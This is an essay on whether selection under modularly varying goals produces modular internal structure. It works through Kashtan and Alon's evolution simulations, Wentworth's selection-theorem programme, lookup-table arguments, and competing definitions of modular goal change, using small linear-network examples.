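# Do Modularly Varying Goals Force Modular Agents? The Case for a Selection Theorem

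## Where the conjecture comes from

Biologists and engineers call a system modular when it divides into parts whose components interact much more with each other than with the rest of the system. A body with a separate heart and liver is modular, and so is a computer with a removable hard drive. Living things are modular at many scales, but computer programs that imitate evolution usually produce networks that work but in which almost everything connects to everything else. In *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported that simulated evolution does produce modules if the goal keeps changing and every version of the goal combines the same few sub-problems. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, have since asked whether this result follows from a general theorem.

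### Parameters, scores and search

A parameter is an adjustable number inside a system, such as the strength of one connection in a neural network (a web of simple units, each of which adds up its input signals, weighted by connection strength, and passes on a result). The values of all the parameters together determine the system's behaviour. A loss function assigns that behaviour a single number for how badly the system did at a task, and a fitness function assigns one for how well it did. The "goals" in this literature are scoring rules of this kind, applied from outside the system, and the system itself need not want anything.

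An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random candidates, scores each one, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats; each round is a generation. Gradient descent works on a single candidate, calculating at each step how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moving all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Developers train today's neural networks with variants of gradient descent, whereas Kashtan and Alon used evolutionary algorithms. Both methods are selection in a broad sense, since each searches through possible systems and ends with one that scores well. However, very different parameter settings can get the same score, so the score alone doesn't determine which one the search will reach.

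### What a selection theorem is

Theorems about what such searches produce have been called selection theorems since September 2021, when the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) proposed a research programme around them in *Selection Theorems*. He defines a selection theorem as a result about which type signatures of agents a selection process will favour in some broad class of environments. The process can be natural selection, machine-learning training or market pressure.

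"Type signature" is a programming term. A function that counts the letters in a word has the signature "text in, whole number out", which describes what kind of thing the function is but not how it works. Wentworth divides the type signature of an agent into three questions. The first is what the agent's high-level components are and which mathematical objects can represent them (representation). The second is what passes between those components, and between them and the world (interfaces). The third is how this abstract description relates to the physical or computational system that implements the agent, such as neurons or code (embedding). A theorem typically assumes part of the answer and derives another part.

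His worked example is coherence arguments. Suppose a trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one she prefers. She starts with an apple, pays a cent for a cherry, another for a banana and a third for an apple. She ends up with an apple again, three cents poorer. Economists call her strategy dominated, because another strategy (refusing to trade) is better in one respect she cares about and worse in none. Coherence theorems, on Wentworth's account, show that any strategy that isn't dominated is equivalent to maximising expected utility, meaning the agent behaves as if it assigned a probability and a value to each outcome and picked the action with the best average value. If a market or a training process eliminates dominated strategies, it will leave only expected-utility maximisers.

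In the resulting type signature, the representation is a utility function and a probability distribution. The interfaces are bet outcomes, which are inputs to both functions; observations, which update the probabilities; and actions, which are the output. The embedding is only behavioural equivalence.

Wentworth does not think the example fits real agents well. In *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, a companion post, he lists assumptions that the theorems usually leave unstated, including a money-like resource and an agent with no internal state that affects its preferences. Financial markets do have such a state. Nobody can exploit them in the trader's way, yet they do not behave like one expected-utility maximiser, and he compares them to a committee of several. *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to an earlier step in the argument. The theorems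 people cite, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, assume that agents' preferences already satisfy certain axioms, and most of them contain nothing about dominated strategies. One of those axioms, completeness, rules out having no settled preference between two options. An agent might lack one between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, even if a dollar were added to either side. If it foresees the trades on offer, such an agent can protect itself by never accepting anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down, so selection against dominated strategies would not remove it. The objection seems right to me, because showing that selection removes a defect does not establish that it produces a particular type of agent without further premises, which can fail.

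The Kelly criterion, a result about betting, shows the same form of argument with selection built in. Suppose a coin lands in a bettor's favour 60% of the time, at even odds, and the bettor may stake any share of their wealth each round. Staking half each time raises average wealth by 10% a round, against 4% for staking a fifth. But over many rounds, staking half nearly always shrinks a bettor's wealth by about 3% a round, while staking a fifth grows it by about 2%. Staking a fifth maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and bettors who maximise it have, with probability 1, the highest growth rate in the long run. Wentworth likes the example because it identifies who will end up with the money without giving any reason why anyone ought to care about the logarithm of wealth.

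Both results are about behaviour. A bettor can survive by acting as though they used a table of probabilities and a logarithm, without representing either internally. A theorem about modules would have to constrain the system's internal structure as well.

### The retina experiment

Kashtan and Alon evolved logic circuits, which combine yes-or-no inputs through elementary operations such as AND, and neural networks with fewer than twenty units. When they selected circuits for computing one fixed function, they got highly non-modular circuits. They also tried changing the goal every 20 generations, altering only one or two parts of it each time, according to Wentworth's 2019 post *Evolution of Modularity*. Changing the goal at random would not have helped, because the population would have had nothing lasting to adapt to.

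The neural networks received input from an artificial retina four pixels wide and two pixels high. Each pixel is on or off, so there are 256 possible images. Certain patterns in the left half count as a left object, L, and certain patterns in the right half count as a right object, R. In the runs with a fixed goal, the task was always "L and R", where the correct answer is yes when the image contains both objects and no otherwise. In the runs with varying goals, the task alternated between "L and R" and "L or R". The two tasks have the same correct answer when the image contains both objects or neither, and opposite answers when it contains just one. Detecting L and R is therefore useful for both tasks, and only the rule for combining the two detections changes.

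Evolution under the fixed goal produced networks with connections running in all directions. Under the alternating goals, it produced networks whose design is clear from the wiring diagram. One group of units handles the left half of the retina, another handles the right, and a small final part combines a signal from each. When the goal switches, only the final part has to change. Kashtan and Alon measured the difference with a Q score, the share of a network's connections that fall inside groups minus the share expected by chance, normalised against randomly wired networks. The networks from the fixed goal scored as non-modular, and those from the alternating goals as strongly modular.

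Kashtan's doctoral thesis, which extends the simulations to RNA folding, also reports a drawback of modularity. Evolution under constant goals typically produced highly optimal systems without modules, whereas evolution under varying goals produced systems with a specific module for each subgoal. These modular systems adapted rapidly when the goal changed but were sub-optimal at any one task.

Varying the goal also made evolution faster than keeping it fixed, even though the population had to change its behaviour every 20 generations. Kashtan counted how many generations a random population needed to reach a given goal. Modularly varying goals consistently lowered the number, with larger reductions for harder goals. *Switching Goals*, the Weizmann Institute's account for lay readers, quotes him on the swap of an "or" for an "and" as a case where the speedup was large. He attributes the speedup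 to the population storing the shared subgoals in its genome, so that it can reach each new goal mostly by rewiring.

All this evidence comes from particular simulations, with tiny networks and a couple of goals that the population faced repeatedly. A 2022 attempt to replicate the retina result mostly failed.

### From the simulations to living things

Wentworth came to the experiments through Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology*. He read them as explaining why evolution produces modular designs in nature but tangled ones in genetic algorithms, though the two are supposed to be the same kind of process. In nature, researchers can fuse a protein subunit to another protein and the subunit still works. They can also swap a bacterium's receptor circuit so that it follows a different chemical, or turn a fly's antennae into legs by manipulating a few genes. If Kashtan and Alon are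 right, genetic algorithms are missing an environment whose demands change piece by piece.

If that is right, functions whose requirements vary a great deal, independently of one another, should end up in separate parts, and functions whose requirements hardly vary should not. Wentworth takes three cases from the book. The first is chemotaxis, the way bacteria swim towards or away from chemicals. Different species have to pursue or avoid different substances, with different trade-offs between speed and energy, and they have separate components for sensing, processing and motion. The second is animals. A new environment may change their food but not their air, or require a new way of moving but not of reproducing, and animals have separate digestive tracts, lungs and limbs. The third is the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins in every cell. Its requirements hardly vary, and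 most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own.

The ribosome is stronger evidence than the other two examples because it is the only one where the theory predicts no modules. Organs are weaker evidence because other pressures, such as selection for shorter connections, might also produce them, and Wentworth says he has seen no quantitative evidence that nature's goals vary in the required way. A commenter on the post noted that a mouth is used for eating, drinking, biting, speaking and breathing. Another replied that modular parts should be expected to be reused this way. That may be right, but it means the number of organs need not match the number of subgoals.

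Wentworth summarised his reading as "modularity in the system evolves to match modularity in the environment." This is a stronger claim than that varying goals produce modules, because the modules must also match the subgoals. A retina network could, for example, divide neatly into one group of units for the top row of pixels and another for the bottom row. It would score highly on a graph measure of modularity, but neither module would detect L or R. Kashtan's thesis reports the stronger result, a module for each subgoal, and Wentworth generalised that result. In a later review of his own post, he extended it to all goal-oriented systems, including trained neural networks, which gave him hope that people could understand the insides of such networks. He added that the view still needed a more formal and general model.

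### The missing theorem

Wentworth (2021) returned to the point on 1 October 2021 in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, which went through the aspects of agents for which he expected theorems. He named internal structure as the problem he then found most interesting. He thought that large agents evolved in sufficiently complex environments do have separate modules for their model of the world, their goals and their search for actions, and he saw the work on varying goals as a promising route to a proof. He wrote that there were empirical results but, as far as he knew, no general selection theorem for the phenomenon. Once there were theorems about the modularity of selected systems, one could go on to prove theorems about agent-like structure inside them.

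Wentworth was explicit that the argument assumes a modular environment, since modules in the system come from goals that vary in a modular way. He expects the environment to be modular because of what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that the world breaks up into chunks that affect distant things only through a small amount of summary information.

There was no general theorem, but in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) had already built a simple model of evolution under modularly varying goals. They could solve it with pen and paper, which is hard to do for circuits and RNA. The model accounts for the rapid appearance of modules and suggests a mechanism for the speedup. However, it is only one model, and a selection theorem has to cover a broad class of environments.

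It is also unclear whether such a theorem should be about agents. In a review of *Selection Theorems* on the discussion site LessWrong, a user called DragonGod admired the programme but objected to the word "agents". Some powerful systems, such as language models that have not yet been trained to act as assistants, do not look like agents as theorists usually picture them, and DragonGod would prefer theorems about whatever an optimisation process produces. The evidence itself comes from the retina networks, which answer a yes-or-no question about eight pixels and which nobody would call agents. The claim that needs proof is therefore about systems in general. This report calls it the matching conjecture: selection under modularly varying goals yields systems whose internal parts correspond to the sub-problems that the goals share.

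## What form a theorem could take

The matching conjecture is still too imprecise to prove or refute. A theorem would have to specify the class of goals, the class of systems, the selection process, and the internal property to be proved, including what it means for a part to "correspond" to a sub-problem.

### Fixing the four things

*Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) specifies all four in a small computer model. Each system is a pair of matrices, or tables of connection strengths. One matrix turns input signals into the activity of intermediate units, and the other turns that activity into outputs, roughly as chemical signals act on proteins that switch genes on and off. The goal is for the product of the two matrices to equal a target matrix. The selection process is an evolutionary algorithm with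 a population of 500, which favours the systems whose product is closest to the target. The internal property, for the simplest goals, is that both matrices are diagonal, so that each signal has its own intermediate unit and output. A score measures this property, from 1 for a diagonal matrix to 0 for one whose entries are all the same size.

The goal in this model never changes, so the model does not test the conjecture directly, but it shows how much must be settled before anyone can prove a theorem. Even the choice of goals needs care. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, from a 2024 AI safety research camp, gives the example of mazes without loops. A program that always follows the left-hand wall solves all of them, so good performance on these mazes implies nothing interesting about a program's internal structure. A wider class of goals makes a theorem easier to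 prove because it gives selection more ways to eliminate the wrong kind of system. It also makes the theorem harder to apply, because someone must then show that a real environment contains all those goals.

Small differences in these choices can reverse a result. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports simulations of gene networks whose target alternated over time. Modularity did not increase at any parameter setting, even when only half of the genes took part in the changing task. An earlier model by Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, with two partly overlapping targets, produced modules. The two models differ in details that are separate from the general idea that goals share parts: whether gene activity takes continuous or discrete values, whether the targets come one after another or together, and whether the disturbances come from mutation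 or from the environment.

### Five claims of different strength

Even with all four things fixed, "selection yields modular systems" could mean at least five things, listed below from weakest to strongest. In the list, an entangled solution is a system that performs as well as a modular one but spreads each sub-problem over all its parts.

| Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
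| A modular solution exists | Building one | A proof that no modular system in the class can do the task, for instance because it needs too many units |
| Modular solutions are among the best | A proof that nothing in the class outscores the best modular system | One non-modular system that outscores every modular one |
| Most good solutions are modular | A way of counting solutions, and a proof that modular ones make up most of the count | A proof that entangled ones make up most of the count |
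| The selection process reaches modular solutions | A proof that the process, from typical starting points, very probably ends at a modular system | Runs of the same process that often end at entangled systems |
| Every competent system is modular | A derivation of modularity from performance alone | One competent entangled system |

The order is only a rough guide. A search can reliably reach a tiny minority of solutions and miss the majority, so neither the claim about most solutions nor the claim about the selection process implies the other.

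The retina networks show that a modular solution exists for their task, since it is visible in the wiring diagram. Friedlander and colleagues call a goal modular when a modular structure can satisfy it, so for such goals a modular solution exists by definition. Whether modular solutions are among the best depends on how performance is measured. Kashtan's modular systems were sub-optimal at any single task, so an entangled system specialized for a fixed goal would outperform them. The modular systems might still do better on average over a sequence of changing goals, if the average includes the time each system spends adapting.

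The simulations suggest the claim about the selection process, and they are evidence against the claim that most good solutions are modular. Friedlander and colleagues note that evolutionary simulations typically drift towards non-modular solutions, even when they start at a modular one, and that non-modular solutions are usually much more common and sometimes better. If that is right, a theorem about systems like these can't be proved by showing that most good solutions are modular, so the proof has to use some feature of the search.

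### One behaviour, two structures

The claim that every competent system is modular fails for a more basic reason, which we can see in a small linear network. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and two outputs, y₁ and y₂. Each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. The goal is the identity map, with y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂, so there are two independent sub-problems, one for each input.

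In the modular solution, both layers are the identity. The first layer sets h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and the second sets y₁ = h₁ and y₂ = h₂, so no connection links the two halves of the network.

In the entangled solution, the first layer rotates the input by 45 degrees and the second layer rotates it back:

h₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and h₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

y₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and y₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2

If the input is (3, 1), the hidden units hold about 1.41 and 2.83. The second layer then gives (1.41 + 2.83)/√2 = 3 and (2.83 − 1.41)/√2 = 1. The output is right for every input because the two rotations cancel exactly. However, every hidden unit depends on both inputs and affects both outputs, so no part of the network handles x₁ alone. Each layer of the modular network gets 1 on the score that Friedlander and colleagues use, and each layer of the rotated network gets 0.

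Varying the goals modularly does not distinguish the two networks. Suppose the network must sometimes double the first number, sometimes halve the second, and so on. The modular network can keep its first layer and put the new multipliers in its second layer. The rotated network can keep its rotation and use a second layer that undoes the rotation and then applies the same multipliers. The two networks again agree on every input, and the same is true for any linear goal. Any score that depends only on behaviour must therefore rate them equally, however many goals it averages over.

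The 45-degree angle isn't special either. The first layer can be any invertible matrix, meaning any matrix whose effect another matrix can undo, as long as the second layer undoes it. Such a recoding changes how the system stores information but not how it behaves. Four numbers describe the first layer of the two-input network, and almost any choice of them works, but a modular first layer needs two of them to be exactly zero. Friedlander and colleagues describe the modular solutions as having measure zero, which means that a solution picked at random has zero probability of being modular. The claim that most good solutions are modular is therefore also false for this class of systems, at least if "modular" means exactly modular.

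A theorem could have a weaker conclusion, that some recoding of the system is modular. Every solution to the identity goal satisfies this, because each is a recoding of the modular solution, so the theorem would show only that the goal splits in two, which we already knew.

If the example had a nonlinear step between its layers, such as a threshold on each hidden unit, an arbitrary rotation would change its behaviour. Real neural networks have such steps, so they have fewer exact recodings than linear ones. They can still have entangled solutions, as the retina networks that evolved under a fixed goal did. The example also does not apply to the model that Kashtan and colleagues solved by hand, which is a single matrix with no hidden layer to recode.

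The rotated network refutes one strong claim about one class of systems, not the whole conjecture. It leaves open whether a realistic search would ever stop at that network. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth sets a higher bar for disproving a claim this loosely worded than for proving it, because a proof can use any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, while a disproof has to rule out all such frameworks.

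### Garrabrant's question

Researchers in agent foundations, the part of alignment that studies what agents are, had already met the same obstacle in a broader form. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, meaning something like a model of the world, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will achieve the goal. *Agent structure problem*, a web page on the idea's history, still classes it as a "pre-formal conjecture". Wentworth regards the question about modules in evolved systems as basically Garrabrant's question for evolved agents. The two questions are not identical, since a system can have a module for each sub-problem without containing a goal or a search.

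The standard difficulty for answering "yes" is the lookup table, a program that stores the right response to each situation and only looks up the matching row. For the retina task, a table of 256 images with a yes or no beside each would be perfect at "L and R", but no part of it would detect L. For any well-behaved agent over a limited period, some table would in principle behave the same way.

Garrabrant did not think such a table directly refutes the idea, because the only way to produce one may be to search for it with something that has an agent-like architecture. His longer version of the conjecture allows the architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to our attention. This version is compatible with the table, but it doesn't help anyone who hopes to find modules inside a finished system if the modules were only in the process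 that built it.

A limit on size is more useful here. A table needs a row for every possible sequence of observations, so with one yes-or-no observation per step it has more than a billion rows after 30 steps. A program that works out the answer stays the same length. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025), Alfred Harwood calculated that a table of n inputs and n outputs, all different, takes at least 2n × log₂(2n) bits, even if its entries are compressed as tightly as possible. A box that contains a 1,000-bit program therefore cannot be using a lookup table once it has given 71 correct answers, because a table for 71 pairs needs about 1,015 bits.

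Harwood fairly calls this a "(very weak!) selection theorem". It rules out one kind of structure without establishing any other, and a program that passes the test might still use a small table for part of its work. But it does get from behaviour to structure, by adding a premise that is not about behaviour.

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* proposes a more ambitious result of the same form. It assigns each program a degree of agent structure between 0 (a lookup table, for example) and 1 (an ideal agent). The hoped-for theorem would give a lower bound on a program's agent structure, based on how long the program has run, how far its performance falls short of ideal, and how long its code is. The write-up stresses that this is not yet a conjecture, because most of the terms are undefined. Even if they were defined, a limit on code length would not rule out the rotated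 network, which has exactly as many units as the modular one.

A comment under Wentworth's 2022 post makes the same point about agents. For any agent that first builds a model of the world and then plans with it, both by gradient descent, the commenter sketches another that improves its plan step by step, never stores a model of the world, and reaches the same plan in the limit. So if agents are judged only by the plans they reach, the best ones need not separate modelling from planning. The second agent generally needs more computation, though, and the commenter suggests trying to prove that the most efficient version has to separate the two.

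### What could be added to performance

A theorem therefore needs a premise beyond good performance. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* divides biologists' explanations of modules into those where modularity is itself an advantage and those where it is a side effect of how evolution proceeds. The candidates for the missing premise divide in the same way. The two small networks are a convenient test of these candidates, because a premise that does not distinguish between them cannot lead to modules in general.

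| | Modular network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Connections in use | 4 | 8 |
| Sum of connection strengths, ignoring sign | 4 | 5.7 |
| Sum of squared strengths | 4 | 4 |
| Second-layer connections that must change when the goal becomes "double the first number" | 1 | 2 |
| Distance the second layer moves, counting all its strengths together | 1 | 1 |

A penalty on connections favours the modular network by four to eight. This candidate has experimental support. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, a review, describes how Clune and colleagues evolved networks on a similar eight-pixel retina. Selection for performance alone gave non-modular networks that adapted slowly to new environments. The team then added a second pressure to reduce connections, which can produce modules. The kind of penalty matters, though. Developers often penalise the sum of squared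 connection strengths when they train neural networks, and that sum is the same for both networks in the table.

A learning dynamic can produce modularity without any explicit penalty on connections. Friedlander and colleagues used the identity goal with two kinds of mutation and kept everything else the same. When a mutation added a random number to a connection strength, the populations reached optimal fitness with non-modular matrices. When a mutation multiplied the strength by a random number, both matrices became diagonal. Multiplying a number close to zero usually leaves it close to zero, so a connection that becomes weak tends to stay weak. The effect also required selection that was not too strict, because strict selection kept the populations stuck at non-modular solutions.

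Plain gradient descent has no such bias in the linear example. Rotating the hidden layer rotates every gradient with it, so the original and rotated networks would have equal losses at every step if trained on the same sequence of goals. For the same reason, the two solutions are equally broad, meaning that small changes to the parameters increase their losses equally. This is awkward for Wentworth, who expects the key theorems to be about optima that are broad and that survive small changes in the environment. Breadth might still favour modules in nonlinear networks, where rotating the hidden layer generally changes what the network computes.

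The remaining candidate, a requirement that the population adapt quickly, is the one most closely tied to varying goals. If the goal changes every 20 generations, a population that takes 15 to readapt spends most of its time performing badly. Doubling the first number takes one changed connection in the modular network and two in the rotated network, so a search that alters one connection at a time needs fewer steps from the modular network. A search that moves all the connections at once has the same distance to cover from either network.

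## What counts as a goal that varies in a modular way

Pressure to adapt quickly can favour modules only if the goals change in a way that modules help with. Kashtan and Alon's 2005 paper gives examples of such change, the retina task and some logic functions, but no general definition. A team from the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, wanted to build a selection theorem on the idea and found it first had to define such change.

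### The 2022 definition

The team started from human reasoning. If people can mentally split a goal into parts, a network that splits it the same way probably exists, because a brain is a kind of network. But a goal might have parts that nobody has noticed, so the team defined modular change by whether suitable networks exist.

A change from loss function L₁ to loss function L₂ is modular if some network N₁ reaches the lowest possible loss on L₁, some network N₂ reaches the lowest possible loss on L₂, and the two networks differ only in the parameters of a single submodule. If they differ in several modules, those modules together count as one. The team considered only networks with many more parameters than the task needs, and expected to replace the yes-or-no criterion with a sliding scale later.

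The goal in the retina task varies in a modular way. Suppose the detectors for L and R each send 1 when their object is present, and a final unit adds the two signals and answers yes if the total is above a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5 the network computes "L and R", and with 0.5 it computes "L or R". The two networks differ only in the final unit's threshold.

However, that test did not require separate detectors for L and R. Both goals depend only on how many of the two objects the image contains, since "and" needs both and "or" needs at least one. A network whose front part computed this number in some tangled way could also keep that part fixed and change only the threshold. The switch between "and" and "or" therefore identifies the combining rule as a separate part but does not determine how the rest of the network is organised. Separate detectors need some further reason, which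 could be that L and R depend on different pixels or that the environment also changes which patterns count as a left object.

### The objection from spare parameters

A reader of the team's work soon raised a more serious problem. A network can often do a task with a small fraction of its parameters. Suppose 100 of a network's 1,000 connections are enough for either of two unrelated goals, such as "L and R" and "an odd number of pixels is on". N₁ solves the first goal with a block of 100 connections and sets the other 900 to zero. N₂ solves the second with the same 900 zeros and a completely different block. The two networks differ only inside the block, so the change counts as modular, and the same construction works for any pair of goals. The team's restriction to oversized networks makes the problem worse, because those networks have spare parameters.

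The reader suggested two repairs. One is to call a change more modular the fewer parameters the changing part needs. The reader thought this would mostly measure how hard the easier of the two goals is, so two easy goals would score well even if they had nothing in common.

This repair has a further problem. A large enough network can contain complete solutions to both goals, with a final unit that outputs one of them. Switching goals then means changing two connections, however hard or unrelated the goals are, so almost every pair of goals would get an excellent score.

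The other repair is to discard the irrelevant parameters before applying the definition. That removes the 900 idle connections, so two unrelated goals no longer pass. It also handles the solutions stored side by side if relevance is judged separately for each network, since N₁ doesn't use the solution to the second goal. The reader expected trouble here too, because of Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once something is optimised against it. "Irrelevant" needs a formal definition, and a network could satisfy that definition without having the intended property. For example, if two connections always cancel each other, each one affects the output on its own, but together they have no effect.

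The team accepted the objection. One member agreed that the first repair misses what they care about, and thought the second was more promising but needed more work. Another suggested judging a module's relevance by how much information it shares with the network's output. That measure can't be enough on its own, because a module can share a great deal of information with the output and still be irrelevant, for example if it copies the input and no other unit reads the copy.

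### Whether the definition is circular

The 2022 definition describes the environment's structure in terms of what networks can do, which looks circular if the aim is to explain the structure of networks. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an AXRP interview by the alignment researcher Daniel Filan, Wentworth explains that the two kinds of structure need separate definitions, because otherwise the claim that selection makes a system's internal structure reflect the structure of the world would be trivial.

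The definition requires only that suitable networks exist, and the team stressed that this leaves open whether selection would ever find them. It therefore isn't strictly circular, and a theorem that selection does find them would still be worth having. But the definition assumes the weakest form of the conjecture, that a modular solution exists. Whether two goals count as modular also depends on the network, so the same pair can qualify for a large network and not for a small one. Anyone applying the theorem to a real environment would have to search for networks instead of examining the environment.

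Definitions that mention only the goal do exist, and Alon's group had published two of them by 2009. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, studied how organisms come to be built so that random mutations often produce something useful. For logic circuits with four yes-or-no inputs, they defined a "language" of goals that have the form

u(x, y, w, z) = f(g(x, y), h(w, z))

Here g takes the first two inputs, h takes the other two, and f combines their outputs. An example is "x differs from y, or w differs from z". Of the 65,536 possible functions of four yes-or-no inputs, by my count only 520, less than 1%, have this form.

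The definition also allows a real test of the conjecture, because a circuit that computes such a function need not be modular. Parter and colleagues also simulated the folding of RNA molecules, but there the goal is a target shape made of separate loops, so every molecule that reaches it is modular by definition. The RNA simulations are therefore weak evidence for the matching conjecture, although they are still informative about speed of adaptation.

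For their linear model, Kashtan and colleagues call a goal modular if one can sort its inputs and outputs into groups so that the outputs in each group depend only on the inputs in that group. Most goals with three or more components don't meet this condition, but almost all goals with two do, because a goal in this model is a required output for a particular input, such as (6, −4) for the input (2, 1). Multiplying the first input by 3 and the second by −4 gives that output, and a similar pair of multipliers exists for any two-component goal whose inputs are both nonzero.

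A third definition comes from research on search methods. In *Defining Modularity, Hierarchy, and Repetition*, de Jong, Thierens and Watson wanted to define modules as features of a problem, so that finding them would be guaranteed to shrink the search. The simplest case is a separable problem, where the best setting of one group of variables does not depend on the others. If seven yes-or-no variables separate into a group of three and a group of four, a search needs to try at most 8 + 16 = 24 settings instead of 128. Under their own looser criterion, a combination of variables can be a module if some of its settings are never the best, whatever the values of the rest. For example, two switches might have to match, while the rest of the problem determines whether both should be on or both off. The pair is not separable, but a search can ignore two of its four settings. For an evolving neural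 network, though, the variables that the search sets are the connection strengths, so the definition again depends on the network.

All three definitions start from a given list of variables. Parter and colleagues assume that x belongs with y and w with z, and Kashtan and colleagues assume that the components of the input are the right units to sort into groups. Starting from a given list avoids the circularity, but it assumes part of what "the same sub-problems" was supposed to mean.

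### Kinds of variation

Under these definitions, goals can vary in several ways that place different demands on a system. In the retina task, the sub-problems stay the same and the rule for combining them changes. In some of the logic-circuit simulations, the rule stays the same and one sub-problem changes. For example, "x differs from y, or w differs from z" becomes "x equals y, or w differs from z". The two goals disagree on 8 of the 16 possible inputs, but a modular circuit has to change only the part that compares x with y. Circuits that evolved under these goals usually needed only one or two mutations to switch.

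When a sub-problem changes, the new one may be familiar but in a new combination, or it may be one the population has never met. Parter and colleagues tested both cases by having populations that had evolved under varying goals compete with populations that had evolved under a fixed goal. Each kind made up half of the starting mix.

| New goal | Runs won by descendants of varying-goal populations: logic circuits | RNA |
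|---|---|---|
| Familiar sub-problems in a new combination | about 75% | about 68% |
| One sub-problem never seen before | about 70% | no significant difference in speed of adaptation |

On randomly chosen logic functions, most of which lie outside the language, the two kinds of circuit population won equally often. The circuits had adapted to a general pattern of change, but the experimenters had defined that pattern in advance, always pairing x with y.

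Parter and colleagues also found pairs of goals that share no modular structure but have solutions only a few mutations apart. Populations that alternated between such goals evolved to switch quickly without becoming modular, and they generally adapted very poorly to new goals. Fast switching between two goals therefore doesn't show that the goals vary in a modular way. This is also a reason to test a system on goals it has not met, which is the purpose of randomly sampled modularly varying goals (RMVG).

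Sub-problems can run in parallel, like the two halves of the retina, or in series, where one needs the other's answer. The 2022 team listed as an open question whether the effect holds in series. For example, a system might read a handwritten digit and then double it. If the handwriting changes, only the reading part has to adapt, as long as its output uses the same code. If the code changes too, the doubling part must also adapt. Both cases can meet the 2022 definition, because some pair of networks keeps the code fixed, but a real search has to find and preserve that code.

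In Kashtan and colleagues' main linear examples, one system can satisfy the changing goals. The first goal is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1), and the second is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). A system that copies both numbers satisfies both goals, so the 2022 definition holds trivially, with N₁ and N₂ identical. No network can satisfy both retina goals, because they sometimes require opposite answers to the same input. Kashtan and colleagues also treat goals whose modular solutions differ slightly, which they consider closer to the earlier simulations.

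Whether the system can tell which goal applies also matters. Suppose a soil microbe lives for a week and may be born in winter or summer. If its genome encodes a season sensor that triggers the right behaviour, its lineage needs no mutation when the season changes. The retina networks had no such signal. If a ninth input had indicated "and" or "or", they would have faced a single fixed goal with nine inputs, and any modules they developed would need an explanation other than varying goals.

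### One family of goals, many decompositions

Even when a family of goals clearly shares sub-problems, the family need not determine what they are. Take all goals of the form c₁·x + c₂·y, where x and y are inputs and the coefficients c₁ and c₂ vary from goal to goal. The obvious sub-problems are x and y. But let s = x + y and d = x − y. Then

c₁·x + c₂·y = ((c₁ + c₂)/2)·s + ((c₁ − c₂)/2)·d

so every goal in the family is also a combination of s and d. The goal 3x + 5y, for instance, is 4s − d. A system with one part for the sum and one for the difference matches this family as well as a system with one part for x and one for y, and any other two independent combinations would do equally well. Drawing the goals at random from a large set does not help if both coefficients change each time, since the coefficients of s and d then usually both change as well.

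It does help to require that only one of c₁ and c₂ changes at a time, and that each changes at some point. When 3x + 5y becomes 3x + 7y, the description in terms of x and y changes in one place. In terms of s and d, both coefficients change, from 4s − d to 5s − 2d. In general, if only c₂ changes, the old and new goals differ by a multiple of y, so a description that changes in one place must have y, or a multiple of it, as a sub-problem. The same argument for c₁ gives x. So x and y are the only sub-problems that fit, apart from their order and scale.

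If the environment instead changed the coefficients of s and d one at a time, the same argument would single out s and d. Both environments would have the same set of possible goals and would differ only in the steps between goals, so the information about which parts are "really there" is in the pattern of change. Theorems that recover hidden parts from varied tasks rely on conditions of this kind, called sparsity conditions.

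The example also shows a weakness of the 2022 definition that is unrelated to spare parameters. Suppose the goal changes from 5x + 6y to 6x + 9y. A network with two hidden units, h₁ = x + 3y and h₂ = x, can compute the first goal as 2h₁ + 3h₂ and the second as 3h₁ + 3h₂, so only one connection has to change. Any two different goals in the family differ by some combination of x and y, and a network can always have a hidden unit that computes that combination. Every pair of these goals therefore meets the definition, so a definition that compares two goals at a time can't distinguish a modular sequence from an arbitrary one. The definition would have to require one division of the network that works for every change in the sequence.

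### Why expect the world to vary this way

Whether real environments change one part at a time is an empirical question, and the argument for expecting it rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth said on AXRP that the physical world has a broad class of abstractions on which many different minds would converge, that these are mostly the abstractions humans already use, and that they consist mostly of information that stays relevant far away. For example, predicting where a water bottle will be takes about six numbers for its position and orientation, although the bottle contains an astronomical number of particles.

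The 2022 team connected this to varying goals by equating the summaries with the features of an environment that can change independently. For example, temperature and terrain are both useful summaries of a habitat, and each can change while the other stays the same. An animal might then have one system for regulating heat and another for moving around.

Wentworth has a theorem for the third part of the hypothesis. In a world where things directly affect only their neighbours, only information that is almost perfectly conserved as it passes along stays relevant over long distances, because noise destroys the rest. For the claim about minds, he points out that babies can learn what "apple" means from one or two examples, although there are vastly many ways to sort images into apples and non-apples. They must therefore start with some idea of what kinds of thing get a word. That seems right,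 but babies and the adults who teach them have the same kind of brain, so the puzzle is weaker evidence that a very different learner would divide the world into the same categories.

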